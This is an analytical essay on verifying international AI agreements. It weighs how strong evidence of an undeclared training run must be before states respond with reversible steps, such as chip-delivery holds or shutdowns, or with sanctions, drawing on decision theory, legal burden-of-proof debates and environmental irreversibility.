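# Matching the Strength of Evidence to the Reversibility of Responses in AI Agreements

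## Why agreements on AI must deal with doubtful evidence

An international agreement on AI would be a set of rules by which two or more states limit, or at least disclose, their work on the most powerful AI systems. Governments might want one because some dangers of advanced systems cross borders, such as making weapons of mass destruction easier to build or slipping out of human control. One large obstacle is trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that a state which restrains itself while its rival does not may fall behind, so governments may refuse any limit they cannot check. Specialists call this checking verification. The side that checks is the verifier, and the other side is the inspected party. In an agreement between two rivals, each side would have both roles.

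Verification seldom produces certainty. One proposal is therefore to let governments respond to partial evidence with steps they can later undo, such as pausing chip deliveries, and to punish only violations they have firmly established.

### What an agreement might forbid

A rule on AI development must apply to something inspectors can observe. The best candidate so far is the training run, which is the computation that produces an AI model, often using thousands of chips for months. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a reference case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. A run above that threshold is a violation unless the state has declared it and lets the other side monitor it.

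Each country's laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving traces. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrow reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something looked wrong, the secretariat would request managed access, an inspection under rules that protect the host's secrets. The two states would agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

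This agreement sets no caps, so both sides keep building, but each gets warning of what the other is doing. Daley concedes that this is a weaker bargain than a cap on capability and that it depends on what the parties believe about the race. A state that expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly has little reason to announce its training runs. Other agreements might go further by banning runs above a certain size or requiring tests before a new model is widely released. The problem of evidence is much the same in each case because, as Baker and colleagues note, the verifier has to find out which models, data and code the chips were actually working on.

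Chips are easier to monitor than models, even though the worry is about models. A model is a file, and people carry the ideas behind it in their heads. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is an industrial installation that draws a great deal of power, needs cooling and dense networking, and depends on a supply chain with few firms at its critical points. Inspectors can count chips, and they can leave small users alone. Baker and colleagues, for example, confine their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months.

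Computation is an imperfect measure of capability. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so a training run below the threshold may eventually produce a model that the threshold was meant to catch. A finished model can also gain abilities without a new training run if its operator lets it compute for longer on each question. Daley defends the training run as a warning sign for the near term but expects that monitors will have to track something else later.

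### Where the evidence would come from

The verifier must check that the inspected party uses its chips as declared and that its declarations are complete. Checking completeness means accounting for all the chips in known data centres and looking for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues, drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, describe six largely independent sources of evidence for these checks.

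The closest source of evidence is the chip itself, whose built-in security features could log traces of its activity for confidential analysis. In the long run, this might leave the smallest margin of error, but it requires great confidence in the hardware, and a state may not trust the supplier. A second source is a network tap, a device that both sides have examined, which intercepts the data passing between chips. Software can then compare this traffic with the declared work.

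In one kind of audit, the inspected party declares what its chips have done. The verifier repeats parts of that work on a small separate cluster that both sides trust, and checks the results against the declaration. Power meters in the data centre provide an estimate of the total computation the chips performed. If the declared work adds up to less than that estimate, some computation is unaccounted for.

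The remaining three sources of evidence rely on people. Whistleblower programmes are simple to set up, but their yield depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews with staff fail when the staff lie well. National intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation, but third parties have trouble checking what an agency reports. Satellite images and public information can supplement all of these sources. A satellite image can show a large building and its power supply, but it shows little about what the chips inside are computing.

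The human sources are available much sooner than the technical ones. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical sources until research has made substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely on testimony, intelligence, satellite pictures and fairly crude meter readings, the kinds of evidence that most often leave room for argument.

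### Why the evidence is often ambiguous

In a hypothetical case, a state has declared a data centre that holds 100,000 AI chips and the work those chips are doing. The verifier's power readings do not match the declared work. No one has either found a forbidden training run there or ruled one out.

A forbidden run would explain power readings that do not fit the operator's declaration, but so might a badly calibrated meter, a hot week that increases the load on the cooling system, a large job that crashed and restarted, or ordinary commercial computing that the operator mistakenly left out of the declaration. The verifier's expectation could also be wrong, because it depends on predicting how much power the declared work should draw on that particular cluster. Baker and colleagues list that prediction among the open research problems.

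Inspecting an AI cluster from the inside would not necessarily show what it is being used for, because one cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. AI clusters fall somewhere between the two because they are easy to see but hard to interpret.

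If the state in the example turns the inspectors away, its refusal is also doubtful evidence, because an innocent state has reasons to refuse too. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement could presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, and that nuclear non-proliferation practice offers a precedent. But chip inventories, connections, network traffic and workloads could show an inspector how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. The state must also consider what a rival might extract from the stored data years later, with better tools.

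So a refusal raises suspicion but is weak evidence that a forbidden training run took place. Baker and colleagues mention another option, making non-cooperation a procedural violation in its own right. That rule seems cleaner because it lets the parties respond to the refusal, which nobody disputes, without deciding whether the run took place.

Engineering may resolve some of this conflict between checking and secrecy. Daley calls for "filterability", meaning monitoring that separates information about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. In six limited verification tasks, researchers have measured and reduced the leakage of information beyond what the check required. Daley acknowledges that he can only conjecture whether the approach would work across a whole agreement, against a state with a serious intelligence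 service.

Even good instruments would leave some doubt, and governments would still have to decide how much to accept. Daley illustrates this with the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgments, not seismological ones, about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The treaty that the parties signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checks.

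Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that politics settles what counts as "adequate" verification. Scientists can narrow the range by measuring instruments' detection limits and the rate of false alarms (evidence pointing to a violation that did not happen). Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable, and some of them use honest uncertainty for their own ends. Daley's example is cavity decoupling, which means muffling a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground hollow. The physics was real, but how practical the method was depended on doubtful assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces an evader would leave, and opponents of a ban could choose whichever assumptions made cheating look easiest. He expects the same fight over how large an undeclared AI run the verifier must be able to catch, with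 what probability, and how quickly.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful than Daley about where technology leads. They think that any one of their six sources, fully developed, could verify compliance alone, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. Daley fears a loop in which sharper analysis catches more violations but also exposes more secrets, so the inspected party restricts its data. That leaves more doubt, which critics in the other country cite to demand still more access. His case rests on the history of arms control, since there is no AI agreement to test it on. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Baker and colleagues are considering what engineers could eventually build, while Daley is considering what governments would allow them to install. On either view, an agreement made in the next few years would have to work with evidence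 that falls short of proof.

### The cost of waiting

The natural reaction to a doubtful reading is to gather more evidence before acting. In many fields, the delay does little harm. For example, an inspector who confirms a year late that an illegal missile silo exists can still insist that its owner destroy it.

A training run produces a model that is stored as a file. Whoever holds the file can copy it to other data centres or send it abroad, and after that the verifier gains little by switching off the original chips, because the model no longer depends on them. Daley argues that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the training and copying provides information but no warning.

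A large training run lasts long enough for someone to interrupt it, whereas an underground nuclear test is over in an instant, so verifiers could only find out about it afterwards. But the time left to interrupt a training run shrinks as it proceeds, and in the case of the 100,000 chips, the verifier does not know how much time is left or whether there is a run at all. Each week of deliberation lets any such run continue for another week, but a hasty shutdown would stop lawful work if the alarm is false.

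Daley proposes building speed into the agreement through monitoring during the run, a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and consequences that escalate from closer inspection to suspending access to each other's markets. He does not work out how strong the evidence must be at each step, and the required strength could differ between steps.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

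No agreement of this kind exists. The United States and China, whose participation would matter most, have only recently resumed official discussions of AI. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an article published the week before the leaders' September summit, reported no official AI talks since 2024, when the two countries declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the dialogue.

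The results since then have mostly concerned communication. On September 20 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, he described this as a channel for talking and nothing like a treaty, and the US trade representative said that export controls on AI chips were not part of the discussion. Days later the two governments announced both the channel and a regular AI dialogue, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. As of mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds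 Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement. At the end of the month, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work in practice. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reported that, in the same week as the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent remotely. Washington can thus already withhold chips and remote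 computing from China on its own authority, outside any shared rule about evidence.

So far, researchers have worked on verification more than negotiators have. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western scholars published on November 24, discusses how the United States and China might check each other's commitments. It covers how to turn broad goals into checkable claims and how the two sides could develop the tools in a way that both trust. It describes the available mechanisms as unevenly developed and calls for more research, more testing, and more contact with the authorities and companies that would have to use them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

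## How much evidence each response requires

The verifier monitoring the data centre with 100,000 chips has a power reading that does not fit the declared work, and must now decide how to respond. People arguing over a case like this tend to conflate how likely the violation is, who has to prove it, and how bad it would be.

The evidentiary threshold is how probable a violation must be, on the evidence, before the agreement allows a given response. Each response can have its own threshold. The burden of proof decides which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle whether a violation occurred. Suppose the verifier has put a hold on deliveries of AI chips, and two months of questions leave everyone as unsure as before. Deliveries resume if the verifier bears the burden. If the inspected state bears it, the hold continues until that state explains the reading.

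The inspected party should arguably bear the burden, at least during an inquiry, because it has the logs. *Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2013) describes a similar problem in American civil courts, where plaintiffs may need the defendant's documents to survive the first hearing but can demand them only if they survive it.

Seriousness is how much harm a violation would do if it were real, regardless of how likely it is to be real. An undeclared run on all 100,000 chips would be serious even if it were improbable, while a declaration filed three days late is trivial even if it is certain. Seriousness affects how much evidence is worth waiting for, but it does not make the evidence stronger.

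### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the inspected party has broken the agreement. Let B be the benefit of acting against a violator, compared with doing nothing, and C the cost of acting against a party that turns out to be compliant. Acting then has an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so it is worth doing when

pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C).

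If a response gains 9 units against a violator and loses 1 unit against a compliant party, the break-even point is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. At that point, an average of one case in ten involves a violator, and the gain of 9 offsets the nine losses of 1. When B and C are equal, the break-even point is 50%.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who might have a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of testing, which produces two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test first. A verifier's equivalent of a test is a closer inspection. But a verifier can also impose a hold during the inspection, which is much of the appeal of reversible responses.

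The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If a more powerful generation of AI doubled both the harm of a missed violation and the harm of a wrongful shutdown, the threshold would not change. Kaplow (2012) makes this point in *Burden of Proof* against the common view that high stakes call for stronger proof, since high stakes also make it worse to let a guilty party go. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to act early or to wait.

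### From a power reading to a probability

The verifier needs a value for p to use the rule. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of sites like this one are hiding a forbidden run, and that the power check flags 90% of cheating sites and 5% of compliant ones. Out of 1,000 sites, 20 are cheating, and the check flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 compliant sites. So 18 of the 67 flagged sites are cheating, and p, the probability of a violation after the alarm, is 27%.

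Compliant sites are so much more common than cheating ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. An alarm is therefore less likely to indicate cheating than most people would guess, given that the check catches nine in ten cheats.

Now suppose an employee reports that the site is running something it has not declared, and that such a report is six times as likely if there is a violation as if there is not. After the alarm, the odds of a violation were 18 to 49. Multiplying the first number by six gives 108 to 49, or a probability of 69%. The inspectors then find that logs are missing for the weeks in question. If missing logs are ten times as likely when there is a violation, the odds become 1,080 to 49, or a probability of 96%.

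Each multiplier depends on how often innocent sites produce the same evidence. Baker and colleagues warn that paying whistleblowers could tempt employees to make up allegations, and suggest paying only for reports that someone can confirm independently. If false reports became twice as common, the whistleblower's multiplier would fall from six to three, and the probability after the report would fall from 69% to 52%.

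Evidence can also lower the probability of a violation. Suppose that after the power alarm the verifier carries out an inspection that would uncover a hidden run 80% of the time, and finds nothing. A clean result is a fifth as likely under a violation as under compliance, so the probability drops from 27% to 7%. Thresholds must also apply when the probability falls, or a hold that was justified when it began will continue after it no longer is.

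### When one source feeds another

Multiplying in this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent: once we know whether the site is cheating, seeing one piece does not change the chance of seeing another. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, accept that no single method is foolproof and hope that the strengths of some will cover the weaknesses of others, like stacked slices of Swiss cheese. This works only if the methods do not all share the same weaknesses.

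They could easily line up here. Perhaps the whistleblower is a technician who heard about the power alarm over lunch and inferred the rest. The report would then have been about as likely without a violation, so its multiplier is one and the probability stays at 27%. Adding the missing logs raises it to 79%, not 96%. Or perhaps a single crash both disturbed the power draw and wiped the logs, in which case the missing logs add much less evidence than they seem to.

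So the verifier has to estimate how much more likely each new piece of evidence is under a violation than under compliance, *given everything already known*. That requires knowing where each report came from, which is what intelligence agencies are least willing to reveal.

### Three packages of responses

A verifier usually has more than one possible response. The table compares three packages of responses, each including the one before it. A supervised shutdown means powering down the data centre for a time while inspectors or sensors confirm that it stays off. One unit is the harm that a hold on shipments does to a compliant state, and all values are illustrative.

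| Package | Cost if compliant (C) | Benefit if violating (B) | Best choice above | Worth doing above, if it were the only option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on shipments | 1 | 9 | 10% | 10% |
| Hold and supervised shutdown | 6 | 19 | 33% | 24% |
| Hold, shutdown and sanctions | 46 | 29 | 80% | 61% |

The hold does little harm only as long as the parties can lift it and largely undo its effects. Adding the shutdown brings 10 more units of benefit if a party is violating the agreement and 5 more units of harm if it is complying, so the shutdown is worth adding when the probability of a violation is above 5/(10 + 5), or 33%. Adding sanctions also brings 10 more units of benefit, but 40 more units of harm, so they are worth adding only when that probability is above 40/(10 + 40), or 80%.

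On these numbers, the power alarm raises the probability of a violation to 27%, which justifies a hold. The whistleblower's report raises it to 69%, which also justifies a shutdown, and the missing logs raise it to 96%, which justifies sanctions. This assumes the three pieces of evidence are independent. If the whistleblower was only repeating the alarm, the final probability is 79%, just short of the level for sanctions.

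The last column covers an agreement with no mild responses, where the verifier must choose between the full package and nothing. It should then impose the full package once the probability of a violation reaches 61%, so after the whistleblower's report it would punish a state that has a 31% chance of being innocent. With the milder packages available, the same verifier waits until 80%, because the hold and the shutdown already secure most of the benefit and sanctions are justified only by the benefit they add. For a state that fears false accusations, I think the best argument for reversible responses is that they raise the evidence needed to punish, even though they also make action on weak evidence more common.

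The thresholds need not rise from one package to the next. Suppose the forbidden run is already under way on chips the state owns, so that stopping new deliveries gains only 1 unit instead of 9. The hold alone is never the best choice in this case, and the verifier should go straight to the shutdown package at 24%. Kaplow makes a related point about multistage court proceedings. By the later stages the parties have already spent much of the money, so continuing costs less and may need less evidence to justify it, although lawyers commonly assume that each stage should demand more than the one before.

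Another way to match consequences to evidence is to divide the punishment. *Stepwise liability* proposes, as a thought experiment, that a plaintiff should win a growing share of the damages with each procedural stage the case survives. Baker and colleagues mention something similar for AI, a penalty that the enforcing parties apply in part or with some probability, so that a state cannot commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones. The packages above don't address this problem, because a series of doubtful incidents would lead only to a series of temporary holds. But partial penalties also fall on compliant parties that look suspicious by bad luck, and those penalties are not reversed.

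### False alarms across fifty sites

A verifier would watch many sites. With 50 sites and the same 2% rate of cheating, one site is violating on average. Each round of checks then produces, on average, 0.9 correct alarms and 2.45 false ones, or nearly three false alarms for every correct one.

Answering every alarm with a hold gains 8.1 units per round and loses 2.45. Adding a shutdown each time gains 17.1 and loses 14.7, which is barely worth it. Adding sanctions gains 26.1 and loses 112.7.

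Even if all 50 sites are compliant, each round has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm, and monthly checks would produce about 30 a year. Holding deliveries to one suspect site is a nuisance, but if each alarm stopped deliveries to the whole country, a compliant state would spend most of its time under suspicion. The calculation also assumes that alarms are independent. A badly calibrated meter may flag the same site every month, and those twelve alarms should not be counted as twelve separate pieces of evidence.

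To make an alarm stronger evidence of cheating, engineers can do more by reducing false alarms than by catching more cheats. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase the probability that an alarm is correct from 27% to only 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would increase it to 65%.

### What legal theory adds

Legal scholars have argued for decades about how much proof a court should require. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not, and criminal courts ask for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Kaplow thinks there is little rationale for either standard, and suspects that 50% appeals to people mainly because it is the only obvious number between 0 and 100. A doctor deciding whether to operate would consider how much the surgery would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one, not just whether the patient is more than 50%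 likely to be ill.

His alternative depends on the decision's purpose. For decisions that regulate future conduct, such as licensing a driver, approving a drug or permitting a merger, the right standard depends on how common harmful and harmless cases are, how often each produces evidence of a given strength, and what society gains or loses by forbidding each. The frequencies and the evidence together give p, and the gains and losses give B and C, so this is the break-even rule in another form. For example, an examiner should be surer that someone drives safely before licensing them to carry hazardous cargo than before licensing them to drive an ordinary car.

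Sanctions for past conduct work differently because they mainly affect behavior before anyone imposes them. The prospect of punishment deters some violations but also discourages lawful activity that might be mistaken for a violation. A state might give up a legitimate large computing job because its power use would look suspicious. On Kaplow's account, the right standard for sanctions depends on how these two effects change as the standard rises or falls, and has little to do with the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

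The 80% figure for sanctions is the least reliable in the table because the break-even rule suits sanctions less well than it suits holds and shutdowns. Holds and shutdowns mostly aim to stop something that may be happening now. The benefit of sanctions lies largely in how other states behave afterwards, which a single B for a single case measures poorly. Kaplow also shows that a stricter standard of proof may weaken deterrence, leading to more violations, more investigations and possibly more innocent parties wrongly found liable. He calls this plausible in some settings, not a general law, but it means that requiring near-certainty before punishing is not automatically safer for the innocent.

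In the main reply to Kaplow, *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, Allen and Stein (2013) object that his approach needs an impossible amount of information. To set a standard for trespass, a legislator would need to weigh the harms and benefits of strolling across a field, parking in it and dumping toxic waste on it, and then update the figures as people learned to exploit each rule. This objection is strong against rebuilding an entire legal system, but weaker against an AI agreement with one main prohibition, a limited number of large sites and a handful of responses. States would still certainly adapt to the thresholds they had agreed to.

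Allen and Stein also accuse Kaplow of ignoring base rates, but his rule for future conduct explicitly includes them. They are right about the arithmetic. If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. The same arithmetic is why the power alarm reaches only 27%.

They themselves think that courts do not, and should not, calculate probabilities. Judges and juries compare the two sides' stories and ask which explains the evidence better, an approach known as relative plausibility. One of their examples is a pedestrian hit by an unidentified bus in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. The 80% figure would be the same whether or not that company's bus was involved, so it seems wrong to hold the company liable on that basis. The 2% base rate in the running example has the same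 problem because it describes other sites. A state could fairly object to being punished partly because of how often others cheat.

That objection has much less force against a temporary hold, which accuses no one. Allen and Stein themselves accept that probabilities can help policymakers judge how a rule performs across many cases. It makes sense for negotiators to use probabilities to set the thresholds for reversible responses, and to require a coherent, specific account of what happened before a formal finding of noncompliance.

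Scholars still disagree about whether probability best explains legal proof. Allen and Pardo (2023), in *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility*, describe a paradigm shift away from that view. *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* counters that neither plausibility theory nor probability theory offers an objective way to measure the strength of evidence, so switching from probabilities to stories does not solve that problem.

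### Can anyone know the probabilities?

Nobody knows the inputs to these calculations, and some are more difficult to estimate than others. Engineers can measure a meter's false-alarm rate by testing it on sites that everyone agrees are compliant. Detection rates are harder, because they depend on how hard the violator tries to hide. Wasil and colleagues note that energy readings are coarse and may reveal only large violations, and that a state could disguise a data centre's energy use by building the centre inside a power plant. The base rate of violations is the hardest to estimate, because there has never been an AI agreement whose violations could be counted.

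The base rate is a guess, so it matters how wrong it can be before the decision changes. After the power alarm alone, the hold is the best package for any base rate between about 0.6% and 2.7%. The case for at least a hold is therefore fairly robust, and it also survives halving the detection rate, which would leave the probability at 16%. But starting from 3% instead of 2% would already justify a shutdown, so the case against going further is fragile. The initial guess hardly matters once all three pieces of independent evidence are in, because sanctions are then the best choice for any base rate above about 0.4%.

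Refusing to estimate the probability does not avoid the problem either. A verifier that sees the alarm and does nothing is acting as if the probability were below 10%, even if no one writes the number down. The objection does rule out false precision, such as a treaty that makes sanctions depend on whether a committee's estimate is 79% or 81%.

### Whose costs count?

A harder problem is that B and C depend on whose welfare is counted, so better measurement cannot settle them. Kaplow's framework assumes one society whose overall welfare the rules should serve, and two rival states are not one society. Each side can do the calculation correctly and get a different threshold. The verifier may put the extra cost of a wrongful shutdown at 5 units and the extra benefit of a justified one at 10, which gives 33%. The inspected party, thinking of its cancelled contracts and delayed research, may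 put the cost at 20, which gives 67%.

They may also disagree about p. Suppose one state thinks one site in 200 is cheating and its rival thinks one in ten is. After the same power alarm at a site, the first state would put the chance that the site is cheating at 8%, too low even for a hold, while its rival would put it at 67%, enough for a shutdown. More data would narrow that gap but wouldn't settle the disagreement over costs. The dispute Daley recounts over three or seven nuclear inspections probably involved both kinds of disagreement.

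Reciprocity helps somewhat, because each state is both verifier and inspected party. A government that demands a low threshold for shutting down its rival's data centres accepts the same threshold for its own. But the pressure is uneven if one side has far more computing power to lose, or is much more confident in its ability to hide things. The parties to a real agreement would set the thresholds by bargaining, and the formula can help them see what they are bargaining over.

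### What "credible evidence" conceals

Negotiators could avoid the bargain by writing that a party may respond to "credible evidence" of a violation. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in two decisions in 2007 and 2009, when it ruled that a lawsuit must make a "plausible" claim to proceed and expressly refused to treat plausibility as a probability requirement. Kaplow reports that lawyers still dispute what "plausible" means, and that rewording the test would not remove the underlying conflict between stopping groundless suits and allowing good claims whose proof is in the defendant's files. Even "beyond a reasonable doubt" means widely different probabilities to different people.

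Courts can use vague standards because judges have the authority to settle each case and, over time, build up precedents. Two rival powers would have very few precedents, and no such judge unless they created one. If one took "credible" to mean a probability of at least 10% and the other at least 67%, they could both agree to the same wording in good faith. Then, if an alarm had a 27% chance of being real, one would stop the chip deliveries and the other would accuse it of breaking the agreement.

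Vagueness makes a treaty easier to sign, and a government may reasonably prefer an unclear agreement to none. But it postpones the argument over what the treaty allows until one side suspects a violation, perhaps with a training run in progress. As an easy precaution, both delegations could work through invented cases before signing, including a power alarm with no other evidence and one backed by a whistleblower, and say which responses they think the wording allows. If their answers differ, they still have a disagreement to negotiate.

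## What makes a response reversible

In the example of the 100,000 chips, a hold on shipments was worth imposing at a probability of only 10% because a mistaken hold did the inspected state only 1 unit of harm. That assumption is reasonable if the state receives its chips a few weeks late and carries on as before, but not if the delay causes it a permanent loss.

Strictly speaking, every loss is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs one way, so someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon's work for good. People who use the word more narrowly often don't define it. A review of environmental research, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found no explicit definition in about three quarters of the articles that relied on the term.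 In arms control, *Approaching Irreversibility in Global Nuclear Politics* describes different parties using the word in conflicting ways.

Fisher and Krutilla (1983) offer a more practical standard in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, calling a decision reversible if someone can readily alter its consequences with negligible losses. A manufacturer that makes too much one month can make less the next, but one that builds too large a factory can't easily get its money back. Sunstein treats the difference as a matter of degree and asks what it would cost to undo the harm. This fits the break-even calculation, because a response that is harder to undo has a larger C, the cost of acting against a compliant party.

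### Four questions

For an AI agreement, a reversible response is a measure that the verifier can lift and whose effects on a wrongly suspected party the two sides can largely undo. Four questions help to judge whether a response qualifies:

1. Can the verifier lift the measure?
2. Can the target regain its position?
3. Can the target recover the lost time, or can someone pay for it?
4. Do the behaviour and trust that the measure changed return?

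*Reversible Experiments*, a paper on nuclear waste, separates the ability to stop using a technology from the ability to undo its bad consequences, and says reversibility requires both. Engineers can dismantle a dam, for example, but Fisher and Krutilla note that sediment will have settled behind it and the banks may have slid into the water, so removing the dam doesn't restore the old valley. Similarly, a verifier can release a shipment of chips it has held, but the buyer may already have lost the data centre space reserved for them.

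The target's position includes its chips, contracts, staff and secrets, and its standing relative to rivals. Lost time is a separate question because nobody can return it. The best available remedies are extra computing power, which may let a developer catch up, and compensation for lost revenue.

Whether trust has been restored is the hardest thing to check. The verifier can see that the chips have arrived, but not whether the other government's officials now regard the agreement as a trap. After one interruption, a government may start paying for its own chip factories or stop volunteering information to inspectors, and it may continue doing so after deliveries resume. Sunstein (2017) observes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that outsiders may never know whether a repair was enough.

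### Mild, temporary, non-violent and compensable

A response's reversibility is different from its severity. Freezing a chip buyer's $5 billion deposit for two weeks is severe, but if the buyer has other cash, returning the money with interest undoes nearly all of the harm. Losing a wisdom tooth, one of Sunstein's examples, is permanent but hardly matters.

A temporary measure can have permanent effects. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, gives the example of a duty to notify another state of some activity. A state might suspend that duty for a month and then resume it, but a notice is useless once the activity has taken place. Conversely, an extra camera at a data centre might stay for as long as the agreement lasts, but a technician could remove it in an afternoon.

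Deleting the only copy of a lawful model is irreversible even though it involves no violence. Guards who force a door and cut the power have used violence, but the operator may be able to switch the machines back on the same day. The Commission's rules prohibit force in response to a breach even if its effects are reversible.

Compensation makes up for a loss without undoing it. A laboratory that misses a deadline because of a hold can receive the contract's full value in cash, but it still won't have the contract. Some losses have no good equivalent in money, which is how Sunstein explains much of the distress over extinct species. A government that wants to be first in AI for military reasons may feel the same way about losing a lead.

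### Four hard cases

The table applies the four questions to responses that are difficult to classify.

| Response | Can the verifier lift it? | Can the target regain its position? | Can it recover or be paid for lost time? | Do behaviour and trust return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day pause for a developer in a close race | Yes | Its chips, but perhaps not its lead | Revenue, but perhaps not first place | Doubtful |
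| Destroyed chips that a supplier later replaces | No | Yes, if the new chips are equivalent | Partly | Unlikely |
| Sanction lifted after customers have left | Yes | Only by winning customers again | Lost sales, yes | Customers may stay away |
| Inspection that exposes a secret | Inspectors can leave | No | Money may cover some commercial losses | Unlikely |

The same pause can be nearly reversible for one developer and not for another, depending on the developer's lead and how much training it has left. Suppose a developer leads its nearest rival by 20 days and has 15 days of training left when the verifier pauses its cluster for 30 days. As compensation, it then receives 50% more chips. If its speed rises in proportion, it finishes on day 40, five days after the rival. With 60 days of training left, the same extra chips would let it finish on day 70, ten days later than planned but still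 ten days ahead of the rival. A developer with a one-year lead would keep most of it without compensation.

Destroying chips is not a reversible response, even though the target may eventually replace them, because nobody can lift the measure. Fisher and Krutilla compare the loss of one machine to the death of one animal in a healthy population. Losing the knowledge of how to build the machine would be much graver, like losing the last breeding pair. Chips are mass-produced, so a new one can replace an old one in a way that a replanted forest can't replace an ancient one. But while ending a hold only requires the verifier to stop interfering, replacing chips requires a supplier with stock and a government willing to release them, possibly the same government that destroyed the originals.

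International law sets a weaker standard for reversibility than the four questions do. Under the International Law Commission's rules on countermeasures, an injured state may suspend its own obligations to make a wrongdoer comply, but as far as possible it must choose measures that allow it to resume those obligations later. Firms may lose business or go bankrupt in the meantime, and the Commission accepts that such side effects cannot be entirely avoided. A suspension could therefore meet the legal standard even if a cloud provider lost its largest clients to two-year contracts elsewhere while it was in force.

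The same rules do little to protect a state that acts on suspicion, because they require an actual wrongful act. A state that takes countermeasures in the mistaken belief that such an act occurred does so at its own risk. If the parties have promised each other chip deliveries, the agreement itself should specify when suspicion is enough to pause them. It could also set a stricter standard of reversibility than the general law does.

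Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of escalation, with more intrusive inspection before a precautionary pause of some or all of the suspect's clusters. A ranking by reversibility might put the pause first, because operators can restart a paused cluster but can't take back information that an inspection reveals. A compliance test can output only yes or no, but if the verifier asks for more detail, even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or some training data. In the most intrusive inspections, the verifier's staff read the code directly. For a developer with valuable secrets and no close rival, a ten-day pause may do less lasting harm than a day of inspection.

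### Why coming information favours reversible steps

The main argument for preferring reversible steps comes from environmental economics. In 1974, Claude Henry showed that options that keep later choices open gain value when more information is expected. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher, separately showed the same thing that year.

Suppose a government can log a redwood forest now or decide next year. Logging now would leave it with land worth 60 next year, plus this year's timber income. Preserving the forest would be worth either 100 or nothing next year, with equal chances, and by then scientists will know which. Without that information, the government would compare 60 with an average of 50 and choose logging. If it waits for the scientists, it can preserve the forest if that is worth 100 and log it otherwise, for an average value of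 80. Waiting adds 20, so the government should be willing to give up as much as 20 of this year's timber income to keep the choice open.

If P is the later value of preserving and D the later value of developing, the gain from keeping the choice open is

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. This can't be negative, because choosing after the answer is known does at least as well on average as choosing one action in advance. Fisher and Krutilla stress that the result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

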